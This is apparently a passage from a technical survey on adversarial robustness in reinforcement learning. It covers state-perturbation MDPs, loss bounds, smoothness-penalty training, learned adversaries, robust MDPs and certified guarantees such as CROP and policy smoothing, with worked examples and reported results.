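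In a small MDP, we can use this equation to calculate exactly how much return a given policy can lose, but finding a policy that loses little is much harder.

### When the optimal policy earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and γ = 0.99. In each state, the agent can stay where it is or move, which takes it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1. It gets a reward of 1 for moving in state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

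Without an adversary, the optimal policy moves in state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3. It receives a reward of 1 at every step, so every state has a value of 100. The adversary can reduce all three values to 0 by showing state 1 as state 2, so that the agent stays, and showing states 2 and 3 as state 1, so that the agent moves. Each of these actions gives a reward of 0.

This adversary cannot affect a policy that ignores its observations. A policy that stays with probability 1/2 whatever it observes has an even chance of a reward at each step, so every state has a value of 50. Zhang and colleagues give the values below for staying probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other two rows follow from the Bellman equation.

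| Probability of staying | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Value of state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step and has no memory. No stationary policy is best in all three states. A policy that was best in all three would need a value of 100 in states 2 and 3, because always staying achieves this. It would therefore have to stay whenever it observes state 2 or 3. It would also have to stay when it observes state 1, because otherwise the adversary could show states 2 and 3 as state 1 and make it move. But a policy that always stays has a value of 0 in state 1, where many other policies do better.

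In an ordinary MDP, the agent can choose the best action for each state separately. In an SA-MDP, its rule for one observation applies in every state that the adversary can disguise as that observation, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another. The best policy therefore depends on where episodes start. Always staying is the best policy if they start in state 2, but the worst in the table if they start in state 1.

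### A bound on the loss

Let ε be the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all states s and all observations ŝ in B(s). Zhang and colleagues state that the adversary can lower the value of any state by at most αε, where

α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R_max

and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The attacked agent behaves like a second policy that chooses actions from π(· | ŝ) in state s, so they could use a general bound on the difference between two policies' returns, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) by Achiam and colleagues.

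At γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 R_max. Returns lie between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so no loss can exceed 200 R_max, and the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.01. If a robot draws its actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of only 0.025σ in the average action.

The constant is also slightly too small. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects it to 2R_max/(1−γ)², or 20,000 R_max here. The original proof left out a factor of 1/(1−γ) in one of its two terms. The cliff corridor provides a counterexample to the smaller constant. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for going ahead and −1 for everything else, and the adversary makes it step aside with probability 0.00001 at each step. The robot then loses 0.1998, which exceeds the original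 bound, αε = 0.1980.

The side-by-side comparison that showed the cliff to be the worst case also gives the corrected constant. One run now uses true observations and the other false ones:

1. Until the two runs first choose different actions, they visit the same states. The chance that they have differed by step t is therefore at most the sum of the average distances at steps 0 to t, where the averages are over the states that the unperturbed run visits.
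2. From the first difference onwards, the rewards can differ by up to 2R_max at every step. A distance at step k therefore contributes at most 2R_max · γ^k/(1−γ) times its size, and with distances of at most ε the total is 2R_max · ε/(1−γ)².

The argument needs only the discounted average distance over the states that the unperturbed policy visits. Andam and colleagues prove the same result. Suppose the distance is 0.5 in 0.1% of these visits and 0 in the rest. The bound is then 10 R_max with the average distance and 10,000 R_max with the largest distance.

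No bound that depends only on ε, γ and R_max can guarantee a much smaller loss, because the cliff is the worst possible environment for a given ε. With the rewards above, the robot on the cliff loses 101 of a possible 200 at ε = 0.01 and 183 at ε = 0.1. Losses are smaller in most environments, where the robot can recover from some errors, but the bound doesn't take recovery into account.

The bound still has some uses. If no allowed observation changes the action distribution, ε is 0 and the agent loses nothing, as with the policy that ignores its observations. The bound also implies that the loss goes to 0 in every environment as ε does, so a small ε is a reasonable goal for training. But experiments are needed to find out how much return a particular reduction in ε will preserve, or whether a policy with ε = 0.2 is safer than one with ε = 0.3, because the bound doesn't determine either.

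### Training policies to be less sensitive

Zhang and colleagues turned the bound into a penalty. For every state the agent visits during training, the penalty measures how much the action distribution can change within B(s). The algorithm minimises its usual loss plus κ times this penalty. The weight κ determines how much return the agent gives up for stability.

The form of the penalty depends on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for controlling simulated robots, usually draws actions from a normal distribution. The penalty is then the largest KL divergence within B(s), which limits the total variation distance. If the standard deviation σ is fixed and the mean of one action coordinate shifts by d, this divergence is d²/(2σ²). A Q-network always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the total variation distance is either 0 or 1. The penalty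 then pushes the preferred action's estimated value above those of all other actions for every observation in B(s).

Each training step therefore includes a search for the most disruptive observation. Zhang and colleagues tried a gradient search with added noise, which may miss the worst observation, and a convex relaxation, which computes an upper bound on how much the network's output can change. This bound is never too small, but it may be too large.

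They tested the penalty on three simulated walking robots and four Atari games, using the noisy search for the robots and the relaxation for the games. For the robots, every number in the normalised observation could change by up to 0.05 or 0.075. In the games, every pixel could change by 1/255 of the brightness range. The table shows the average return for three of the games, first without an attack and then under the strongest attack.

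| Task | Ordinary training | Plain adversarial training | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 30 → 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

The penalty helped in every task, but by very different amounts. Under attack, the agent still lost 60% of its return in Hopper and 8% in Humanoid. In Humanoid, the penalty also raised the return by a quarter when there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes learning easier in this task, where each observation contains 376 numbers. In Freeway and BankHeist, the agent scored somewhat lower when there was no attack. In Pong, the relaxation proved that no allowed perturbation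 could change any of the agent's actions in the recorded games, so none could change its score.

The results also varied between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained PPO with and without the penalty at least 15 times per robot. Most of the agents trained with the penalty kept more of their return under attack than those trained without it.

### Why plain adversarial training did poorly

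In supervised learning, adversarial training means training on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to let the agent act on perturbed observations and learn from the rewards. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a method for Q-networks, proposed by Behzadan and Munir, that adds perturbed states to the stored experience from which the network learns.

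One problem was weak attacks during training. In the PPO experiments, the attack perturbed observations to resemble low-value states. But an action that suits a low-value state may not be bad in the true state, so the agent got little practice against harmful perturbations.

Unlike a classifier's training images, an agent's training data depend on its own behavior, so a walking robot that falls after a few steps collects only data about falling. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations compound along a trajectory. Attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing to learn from, while weak attacks add little robustness. In Hopper, the return measured without an attack fell to 174 when the adversary acted in half of the training steps, and to 6 when it acted in all of them.

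### Adversaries that plan ahead

Many attacks choose each false observation for its immediate effect on the agent's action. An optimal adversary plans over the whole episode, and may let the agent take a harmless action now if that leads to a state where the agent is easier to mislead. This adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP, so reinforcement learning can train it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network as the adversary and gives it a reward of −1 for every 1 the agent earns. The adversary has to interact with the agent but needs no access to the agent's network.

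The learned adversary was the strongest of the six attacks tested. In Ant, a four-legged robot, an ordinary PPO agent had a return of 5,687 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268 by making the robot almost stop. The learned adversary made it walk backwards, which gave a return of −872. In HalfCheetah, the corresponding returns were 7,117, 489 and −660. Tests with the earlier attacks had therefore missed much of the possible damage. The learned adversary only approximates the optimal one, so the worst-case return may be even lower.

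Neural networks explain only part of this vulnerability to perturbed observations. Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on a small grid using a table of values, which has no approximation error. The agent had to reach a goal and avoid traps, while an adversary could show it any neighbouring cell in place of its own. The agent reached the goal easily without the adversary but repeatedly walked into traps with it. A smoother network could not have helped, because the correct actions in neighbouring cells differ.

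Memory helped on the grid, where a policy with eight memory states earned almost the full reward. If an adversary follows a fixed rule, the agent faces a partially observable MDP. A single observation does not identify the state, but a series of observations and actions may narrow it down. A robot that appears to be in cell 7 can rule out that cell if it was in cell 3 a moment ago. The adversary on the grid was fixed, however, and a new one trained against the policy with memory might do more harm.

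For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues alternated between training the agent and training the adversary, and gave some agents a recurrent network, which can remember past observations. They trained 21 agents for each setting and report results for the one with median robustness. The second figure in each cell is the lowest return under hundreds of adversaries.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
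|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| Earlier adversarial training | 2,755 → 291 | 4,058 → 733 | 3,469 → −672 | 5,241 → 447 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| Memory | 3,060 → 784 | 2,785 → 1,259 | 5,696 → −513 | 5,609 → −886 |
| Learned adversary | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
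| Learned adversary and memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
| Learned adversary, memory and penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

Memory alone did little, because training without false observations does not reward an agent for learning to correct them. Combining all three methods was the most robust approach in every task. In Ant, training against a learned adversary barely helped without the smoothness penalty, which suggests that much of the weakness there was in the network. In HalfCheetah, the penalty alone halved the normal return, while the combination kept most of it.

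Earlier adversarial training achieved a return of 2,755 without attack in Hopper in these experiments, compared with at most 174 in the 2020 paper, so the collapse of learning was not inevitable. But the agent still earned less under attack than one trained ordinarily.

### Perturbing only a few steps

An adversary does not have to act at every step. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Lin and colleagues compared attacks on every step with attacks on selected steps in five Atari games. The selective attack reduced the score just as much with a quarter as many perturbations. Their second attack, which aimed to lead the agent to a particular state, succeeded more than 70% of the time.

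The timing of a perturbation matters because, by the performance difference lemma, a wrong action barely lowers the return when the actions are nearly equal in value. In Pong, for example, the position of the paddle hardly matters while the ball is moving away, so a perturbation then has little effect, but a single perturbation just before the ball arrives can lose the point.

The number of perturbations matters more when the agent can recover from each one. In the cliff corridor, one attack at the first step can destroy the whole return, and further attacks add nothing. Beside the kerb, ten attacks reduce the return by at most 20 if the robot can step back up. A limit on the number of attacks therefore protects an agent only where it can recover.

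The basic smoothness penalty weights every state the agent visits equally. WocaR-RL instead weights each state by the gap between its normal value and the worst-case value of its worst action, according to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), which compares WocaR-RL with its own method. This weighting lets the network become stable where mistakes do serious harm while remaining sensitive elsewhere, but it requires an additional network to estimate the worst-case values.

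### Recent defences

In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) studied pruning, in which an algorithm sets some of a policy network's weights to zero. They multiply the sizes of the layers' weight matrices to get a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these sizes, so it cannot raise the limit or the bound on the loss under attack derived from it.

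This result doesn't fully support the title, because the true sensitivity can rise while the limit falls. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units that both copy the input x, and output weights of 5 and −5. Its output is 5x − 5x = 0 for any x, so perturbing x has no effect. If pruning removes the weight of −5, the output becomes 5x. The limit falls from 10 to about 7.1, but the true sensitivity rises from 0 to 5. The theorem also applies only if the other weights stay the same, and further training can make them larger.

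Moderate pruning helped in experiments on three simulated robots. Pedley and colleagues compared pruned networks with an unpruned one that already used the smoothness penalty. The best results came from removing about 30–50% of the weights in Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% in HalfCheetah, which raised returns under attack to 1.1 to 1.6 times those of the unpruned network. In Walker2d, robustness collapsed when more than half of the weights were removed. The tests used four standard attacks but not the learned adversary from 2021, so worst-case returns may be lower.

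Incomplete testing can make an agent seem robust. In their paper on importance sampling, Andam and colleagues found that the settings that make a learned adversary strong against one agent often make it weak against another, so testers can miss the settings that work against a particular agent. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned adversaries, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

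Andam and colleagues propose a defence that estimates the worst-case return from ordinary training episodes, without running an adversary. It calculates how likely each recorded action would have been under the worst observations, divides this by the action's actual probability, and weights the episode by the product of these ratios. The method needs no extra episodes or networks, and they report better worst-case returns than earlier defences in simulated robot tasks.

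These products become unreliable over long episodes, as with any importance sampling. If the worst observations make each action 10% less likely, the weight is 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.00003 after 100. Andam and colleagues therefore use shorter windows of each episode and gradually increase the size of the perturbations during training. The estimate then includes damage that builds up within a window, but not damage that takes longer to appear.

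Another difficulty is choosing the weight κ of the penalty. In the 2021 experiments, the largest weight for Hopper reduced the normal return to 1,436, and no weight made the agent as robust as training with a learned adversary did. The other 2026 paper by Andam and colleagues adjusts the weight automatically, raising it when the policy's worst-case return falls below a set minimum and lowering it otherwise. The paper also derives bounds that combine the smoothness penalty with the objectives of two other defences. These bounds help explain why adding the penalty to those defences has improved them in practice, although every bound still contains the factor 1/(1−γ)².

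### Worst-case transitions

All these defences assume that the environment behaves as it did in training. The robust MDP, developed separately by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in the mid-2000s, drops that assumption. The agent observes the true state, and an adversary, usually called nature, picks the next-state distribution that is worst for the agent from a set U(s, a).

The robust Bellman operator is

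(T_rob V)(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ min_{P ∈ U(s,a)} E_P[V(s′)] }.

This operator is also a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a single worst-case value function. The greedy policy for this function has the best worst-case value in every state. Robust MDPs of this kind therefore have an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, which SA-MDPs may lack.

The difference comes from how the two models define the adversary's options. For a fixed policy, the adversary in an SA-MDP also chooses among distributions of the next state, one for each observation in B(s). But these distributions depend on the policy, so if the agent changes its action for one observation, the adversary's options change in every state it can disguise as that observation. In a robust MDP, the sets of distributions are fixed in advance, so the agent can improve its action in one state without giving the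 adversary new options elsewhere.

In the cliff corridor with a wet floor, nature can make up to one in a hundred forward steps end in a fall. With γ = 0.99, the worst-case value v of a cell satisfies v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99v, so v is about 50.3, compared with 100 on a dry floor. A fenced corridor where falls are impossible and each step gives a reward of 0.8 has a value of 80, so the robust agent chooses it over the cliff corridor. The agent gives up 20 if the floor is dry and gains about 30 if the floor is as slippery as the model allows.

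### Rectangularity and caution

The robust Bellman operator takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if each transition distribution can vary independently of the others, an assumption called rectangularity. The assumption is reasonable when the uncertainty comes from measuring each transition separately, but less so when one unknown quantity, such as a robot's mass or floor friction, affects many states at once.

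Suppose a delivery robot has to travel out and back, and the wind blows from either the east or the west all day. On the open route, each leg takes 15 steps against the wind and 5 steps with it, so the round trip always takes 20 steps. A sheltered route always takes 25. Under rectangularity, the worst case combines an east wind on the way out with a west wind on the way back. The open route then takes 30 steps, so the robust agent chooses the sheltered one, which is 5 steps longer under either wind that can actually occur.

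Rectangularity makes an agent too cautious when no single model is the worst in every state. It does no harm in the cliff corridor, because a wet floor is bad everywhere, so nature would choose the same floor in each cell whether it chose once or separately for each cell.

Without rectangularity, the agent can't choose its best action from the next state's value alone, because nature's choice on the return leg depends on its choice on the outward leg. Memory also becomes useful. Suppose the robot can return by a sheltered route that takes 12 steps. If the outward leg was slow, the wind will help on the way back, so the robot should take the open route and finish in 20 steps. If the outward leg was fast, it should take the sheltered route and finish in 17. A policy without memory has to choose the same route in both cases.

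With two possible winds, we can calculate the return of a policy under each. But 30 yes-or-no unknowns, each affecting many states, give about a billion possible models. Wiesemann and colleagues proved in 2013 that, for general sets of models, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases. They also studied an intermediate assumption, under which the unknown transition probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on each other, but those for different states cannot. Efficient methods exist under this assumption, but the best policy may have to choose its actions at random.

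Deep reinforcement learning usually replaces the exact minimum with a trained opponent. Pinto and colleagues introduced this method in 2017, using an opponent that disturbs a simulated robot as it learns its task. The robot became less sensitive to changes in mass and friction. An opponent that can apply a new force at every step has about as much freedom as nature under rectangularity. *Reward-Preserving Attacks* notes that limiting the disturbances to a few physical parameters often gives more plausible changes. For the delivery robot, an opponent limited in this way would choose one wind for the whole trip, and the robot could then learn to use the open route. However, a trained opponent may fail to find the worst case, which the exact minimum would identify.

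## Proving a guarantee for a whole episode

A certificate is a proved lower bound on performance under every perturbation within a stated budget, so it also covers attacks that no trained opponent has found. A certificate for an image classifier covers a single prediction, but one for an agent has to cover a whole episode, in which one changed action can lead to states that nobody has checked.

### Certifying one action at a time

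The simplest approach treats each action like a classifier's prediction. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, do this for Q-networks. They average the network's action values over many noisy copies of the observation, using Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The averaged values change slowly with the observation, so the best action stays the same under any perturbation shorter than

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

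Here q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the best two actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, the certified radius r is 0.13.

If the certified radius exceeds the adversary's limit at every step and the environment is deterministic, the return cannot change. This argument fails if even one step is uncertified. Suppose a robot has to take ten steps along the corridor, and an adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.2. The certified radius is 0.3 at every step except the fourth, where it is 0.1. The robot is guaranteed the first three rewards, but at step 4 it may step aside. The last six certificates apply to cells it may no longer be in, so the guaranteed return is only 3, even though nine of the ten actions are certified.

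The radius depends on the gap in value between the two best actions, so certificates for single actions often fail at steps where a wrong action would reduce the reward only slightly. Wu and colleagues found that in Pong the radius rose while the ball flew towards the agent's paddle and fell sharply once the opponent had missed.

### Following every possible action

We can get a better guarantee by following both of the robot's possible actions at step 4 and certifying the states they lead to. If the edge is a low kerb and we certify its step back up, the robot's worst return is 8 instead of 3.

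Each uncertified step can double the number of runs to follow. Three uncertified steps on every branch give 8 runs, and ten give 1,024. If the agent has five possible actions at every step, ten steps give about 9.8 million. Branches sometimes meet again, as when the robot returns to the path, and the search then needs to continue from that state only once.

CROP's local certificate is a search of this kind. At each state, the algorithm finds the actions that a perturbation of size ε could cause, follows each one, and records the lowest return. It then raises ε to the next value at which another action becomes possible. The result holds for one starting state in a deterministic environment. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps in Pong and Freeway, but only 10 in CartPole and a driving task. A search took between a few hours and five days.

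In Freeway, an agent trained to minimise a worst-case loss had a certified return of 2 points when the image at every step could be perturbed by up to ε = 1.2. Here ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the change to an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. At ε = 1.5, the agent's best reported result was 1 point.

Statistical errors also compound during the search. Each radius comes from random samples and may be wrong with probability α, which Wu and colleagues set to 5%. If the search covers N states in which the adversary could change the action, the whole certificate's confidence is 0.95^N, which is 60% for 10 states and 0.6% for 100. Setting α to 0.05% would restore 95% confidence for 100 states. With 10,000 samples per state, this would widen the margin of error in each value only from 1.2% to 1.9% of the value range.

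### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly and let individual actions change. At each step, the agent adds new Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation and acts on the result. The adversary has one budget B for the whole episode. If its perturbations have lengths b₁, …, b_H, then

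√(b₁² + … + b_H²) ≤ B.

It can divide the budget as it likes, for instance by saving all of it for the moment before the ball reaches the paddle.

Suppose the noisy agent reaches a certain return with probability at least p when there is no adversary. Under any adversary with budget B, it still reaches that return with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This holds for any policy and environment, even if the agent sees only part of the state.

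### When the adversary reacts

Cohen and colleagues' certificate for classifiers works because perturbing an input shifts the distribution of its noisy copies without changing the distribution's shape. The overlap between the shifted and unshifted distributions therefore depends only on the length of the shift. If an adversary had to choose all its perturbations before the episode, we could treat the series of observations as one long input and use the same proof.

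An adversary that watches the agent can adapt its attack to the agent's actions. Suppose the agent goes left when its first noisy observation is negative and right otherwise. The adversary learns the sign of that observation from the action. It can then shift the second observation up after a left move and down after a right move. This shifts half of the distribution up and the other half down, so the attacked distribution is no longer a shifted copy of the original.

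Kumar and colleagues closed this gap with an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Consider all outcomes that have probability p without an attack. By the original lemma, the outcome that an attack makes least likely consists of the episodes whose probability density rises least, or falls most, under the attack. The environment responds to a given history in the same way with or without an attack, so its probabilities cancel and only the noise matters.
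2. Randomising does not help the adversary, because some deterministic rule for reacting is at least as harmful. Spending the whole budget never weakens the worst case either.
3. Now work backwards from the end. Given everything that has happened up to some step, the remaining perturbations are an ordinary shift of Gaussian noise, and only the length of the shift affects the worst case. We can therefore merge the perturbations of two successive steps into the earlier one. Lengths of 3 and 4 become a length of 5, because the budget adds squares.
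4. Repeating this moves the whole budget to the first observation. What remains is two normal distributions a distance B apart, which gives the formula.

Reacting does not help in this worst case because the first observation decides the return. Kumar and colleagues use a one-step game of this kind to show that the bound is exact. The agent earns the reward if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a cutoff, and the adversary raises that coordinate by B.

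### What the formula guarantees

For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. With B = σ, the guaranteed probability is Φ(0.645), or 0.74. The table gives other cases:

| Probability without attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

If the adversary perturbs all H steps of an episode equally, each perturbation can have length B/√H, which is B/10 for 100 steps and about B/32 for 1,000. σ therefore has to grow in proportion to √H to keep the same guarantee against perturbations of a fixed size at every step.

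This growth is slower than a step-by-step argument would give. Suppose each of 100 perturbations has length 0.01σ. Each one changes the distribution of the noisy observation by a total variation distance of 0.004. Running the attacked and unattacked agents side by side, as in the cliff argument, shows only that the probability of reaching a given return falls by at most 1 − 0.996^100, or 33 percentage points. The formula gives B = 0.1σ and a fall of at most 4 points. Over H steps, shifts of length b in the same direction add up to Hb, but the independent noise in that direction adds up to about √H·σ, so the ratio of the total shift to the noise grows only in proportion to √H.

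To certify an expected return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to every possible threshold and add up the results. For example, suppose an agent scores at least 1 point with probability 0.99 and 2 points with probability 0.8. Its expected score is 0.99 + 0.8 = 1.79 without an attack, and at least 0.91 + 0.44 = 1.35 under an attack with B = σ.

### When the worst case is unrealistic

The certificate has to allow for environments in which one perturbation affects all later rewards. The cliff corridor is like this, but a full game of Pong is not, because it is played to 21 points and each point hardly affects the next. Kumar and colleagues obtained a useful certificate for a one-point game, which lasts about 100 steps, but not for the full game.

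Sampling error contributes to this failure. Kumar and colleagues estimated the distribution of returns from 10,000 episodes. For the full game, their method subtracts about 0.014 from each observed frequency to reach 95% confidence, so p would be only 0.986 even if the agent won every point in all 10,000 games. If an adversary could use a perturbation of size σ on each of 21 points, its total budget would be √21·σ, or 4.6σ, and the formula would guarantee a probability of only 0.009 for the top score. For a game of one point and a budget of σ, the same method would guarantee a probability of 0.89 for a win.

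### Certified and observed performance

The true worst-case return lies between the certified bound and the lowest return that any tested attack achieves. Kumar and colleagues measured both in CartPole, one-point Pong, 250 steps of Freeway, and Mountain Car, where a car has up to 999 steps to climb a hill. Their attack used its budget only at steps where it could make the agent choose an action with a much lower estimated value.

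In CartPole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agents' certified return was higher than the observed return of undefended agents under attack. An undefended agent's worst-case return is at most its observed return, so the smoothed agents were more robust at the attack budgets where this held, subject to the 95% confidence level of the estimates.

The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The certificates may be loose for these tasks, but the attack may also have been too weak. An adversary cannot know which noise the agent will add next, so it is hard to find a perturbation that reliably changes the action.

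### Comparing the certificates

CROP also includes global certificates, which add noise to whole episodes much as policy smoothing does. They assume each perturbation has length at most ε, so the total budget is at most ε√H. When ε√H = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. Wu and colleagues note that their proof does not cover an adversary that reacts, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same bound on the median for such an adversary.

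CROP's global bound on the expected return is much weaker than the bound from the threshold method of Kumar and colleagues. When ε√H = σ, CROP's bound subtracts 80% of the range of possible returns, while the threshold method's subtracts at most 38%.

The local search can succeed where global certificates fail. In the Freeway example, perturbations of 1.2 at each of 200 steps amount to a total budget B of 17. The search used σ = 0.75, so B/σ is near 23, and the smoothing formula guarantees practically nothing. But the local method has to average 10,000 noisy copies of the observation before every action, which took 2 to 9 seconds on Wu and colleagues' hardware, whereas policy smoothing uses one noisy copy.

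*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the separate thresholds with one optimisation problem. It bounds how far an attack can move the distribution of episodes, then finds the lowest expected return within that bound. It reports higher certified returns than policy smoothing as the budget grows in CartPole and, especially, Freeway, although the difference shrinks as σ increases.

A better worst-case bound cannot explain this improvement. We can extend the one-step game so that the reward falls gradually as the first coordinate rises, with any distribution of returns. Shifting that coordinate by B then attains the smoothing bound at every threshold at once, so no valid method that uses only the returns of noisy episodes can guarantee more in general. If the higher certificates are valid, the gain must come from practical details such as the choice of thresholds or the allowance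 for sampling error.

Mu and colleagues' method also covers other kinds of budget, including a limit on how many actions an adversary may change. Covering this limit requires the agent itself to take the worst action with a set probability at every step.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAMP, which keeps the smoothing certificate but changes the training. Agents for policy smoothing usually train on noisy observations, which does not directly increase the budget they can withstand. CAMP adds a loss based on the certified radius of each action. Because this loss can lead to overestimated Q-values, a separate network learns the values in the usual way, and the agent imitates that network's actions. In their best comparison, Wang and colleagues report twice the certified expected return of earlier training methods. The method is limited to deep Q-learning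 with discrete actions.

### The cost in ordinary return

The noise needed for a certificate also makes the agent's task harder when nobody is attacking. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.95 at σ = 1 and 0.80 at σ = 2 when there is no attack. For an attack budget of 1, the smaller noise gives a higher guaranteed success probability, 0.74 compared with 0.63. For a budget of 2, the larger noise gives the higher guarantee, 0.44 compared with 0.36, but without an attack the agent fails four times as often as it would with the smaller noise.

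How much noise an agent can tolerate depends on the task and its training. In Freeway, Wu and colleagues found that agents trained with the smoothness penalty kept their normal score even at σ = 4, four times the full range of pixel brightness, when they averaged many noisy copies. The scores of ordinarily trained agents fell quickly as σ grew. In Pong, values of σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the agents. At σ = 0.03, a total perturbation budget equal to σ, spread evenly over 500 steps, allows a perturbation of length 0.0013 at each step. Changing one pixel by a single brightness level, 1/255, is about three times as large.

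The Atari attacks in the previous section could change every pixel of every frame by 1/255. Over 250 frames of 84 × 84 pixels, this adds up to a budget of 5.2. To turn a success rate of 0.95 into a guarantee of 0.74 against such an attack, policy smoothing would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 5.2 to every pixel, and the agent would still have to succeed 95% of the time with that noise.

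## Is robust reinforcement learning harder than robust supervised learning?

Most of the arguments that robustness is harder to achieve in reinforcement learning also have a counterpart in supervised learning, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. In reinforcement learning, the arguments are that an error can do harm beyond the step where it occurs and change later inputs, that an adversary can choose when to act and where to lead the agent, that training targets move as the policy changes, and that a best robust policy may not exist in the usual class of policies. "Harder" can also mean that the same perturbation does more damage or that learning takes more data, and the evidence for these two meanings points in different directions.

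### The cost of one error

In the worst case, an error in an MDP loses far more than one step's reward. In the cliff corridor, a 1% error rate over 100 steps causes about 37 times as much loss as it does over 100 separate predictions.

Some of this gap comes from how we score the task. Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes 100 words, has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, and is useful only if the whole transcript is correct. It succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, even though no word in the transcript affects the next one. A robot that earns its only reward at the far end of the cliff corridor has the same success rate.

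The claim also fails in MDPs where every error has a small, fixed price and the agent knows how to recover.

### Feedback can spread errors or correct them

An agent's errors change its later inputs, as happens with any supervised model that reads its own earlier outputs. But this dependence can also help, because an agent that sees the result of an error can correct it.

Suppose gusts of wind push a robot sideways by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the robot ignores its position, its typical offset after 100 steps is 10 cm. If at every step it corrects half of the offset it observes, the variance v of the offset settles where v = v/4 + 1, so the typical offset levels off at about 1.2 cm, however long the robot walks. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm raises this to only about 1.3 cm.

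The correction also limits what an adversary can do. If every position reading can be wrong by up to 1 cm, the false readings add at most 0.5 cm to the offset at each step, while the correction removes half of the existing offset, so the adversary can add at most 1 cm in total. A classifier that sees an image only once cannot correct its answer in this way.

This protection depends on stability. If the robot overcorrected by a factor of more than two, each correction would enlarge the offset.

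### An adversary that leads the agent to its weak points

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, consider the problems of reinforcement learning "orders of magnitude more complicated" than those of traditional machine learning, because an adversary can interfere with observations, actions, transitions or rewards. This gives a defender more to protect, but it does not show that any one of these is harder to protect than a classifier's input.

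A more specific difference is that an adversary can steer the agent. In one attack that Xu and colleagues describe, the adversary plans a series of actions for the agent to take, perturbs the observations to produce them, and revises the plan after each step.

In the usual test of a classifier, the adversary receives an image from a fixed distribution and can change it only slightly. If 0.1% of images have a harmful perturbation within reach, the adversary can cause errors only on those images. Now suppose that 0.1% of an agent's visits in ordinary episodes are to states where it would make a disastrous choice. The agent would look as safe as the classifier in a test on those episodes, but if an adversary can lead it to such a state from any starting point, the adversary can cause a disaster in every episode.

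How much this matters depends on how much the adversary can influence the episode. If the agent uses policy smoothing, for instance, the adversary cannot lower the guaranteed probability of success by reacting to the agent.
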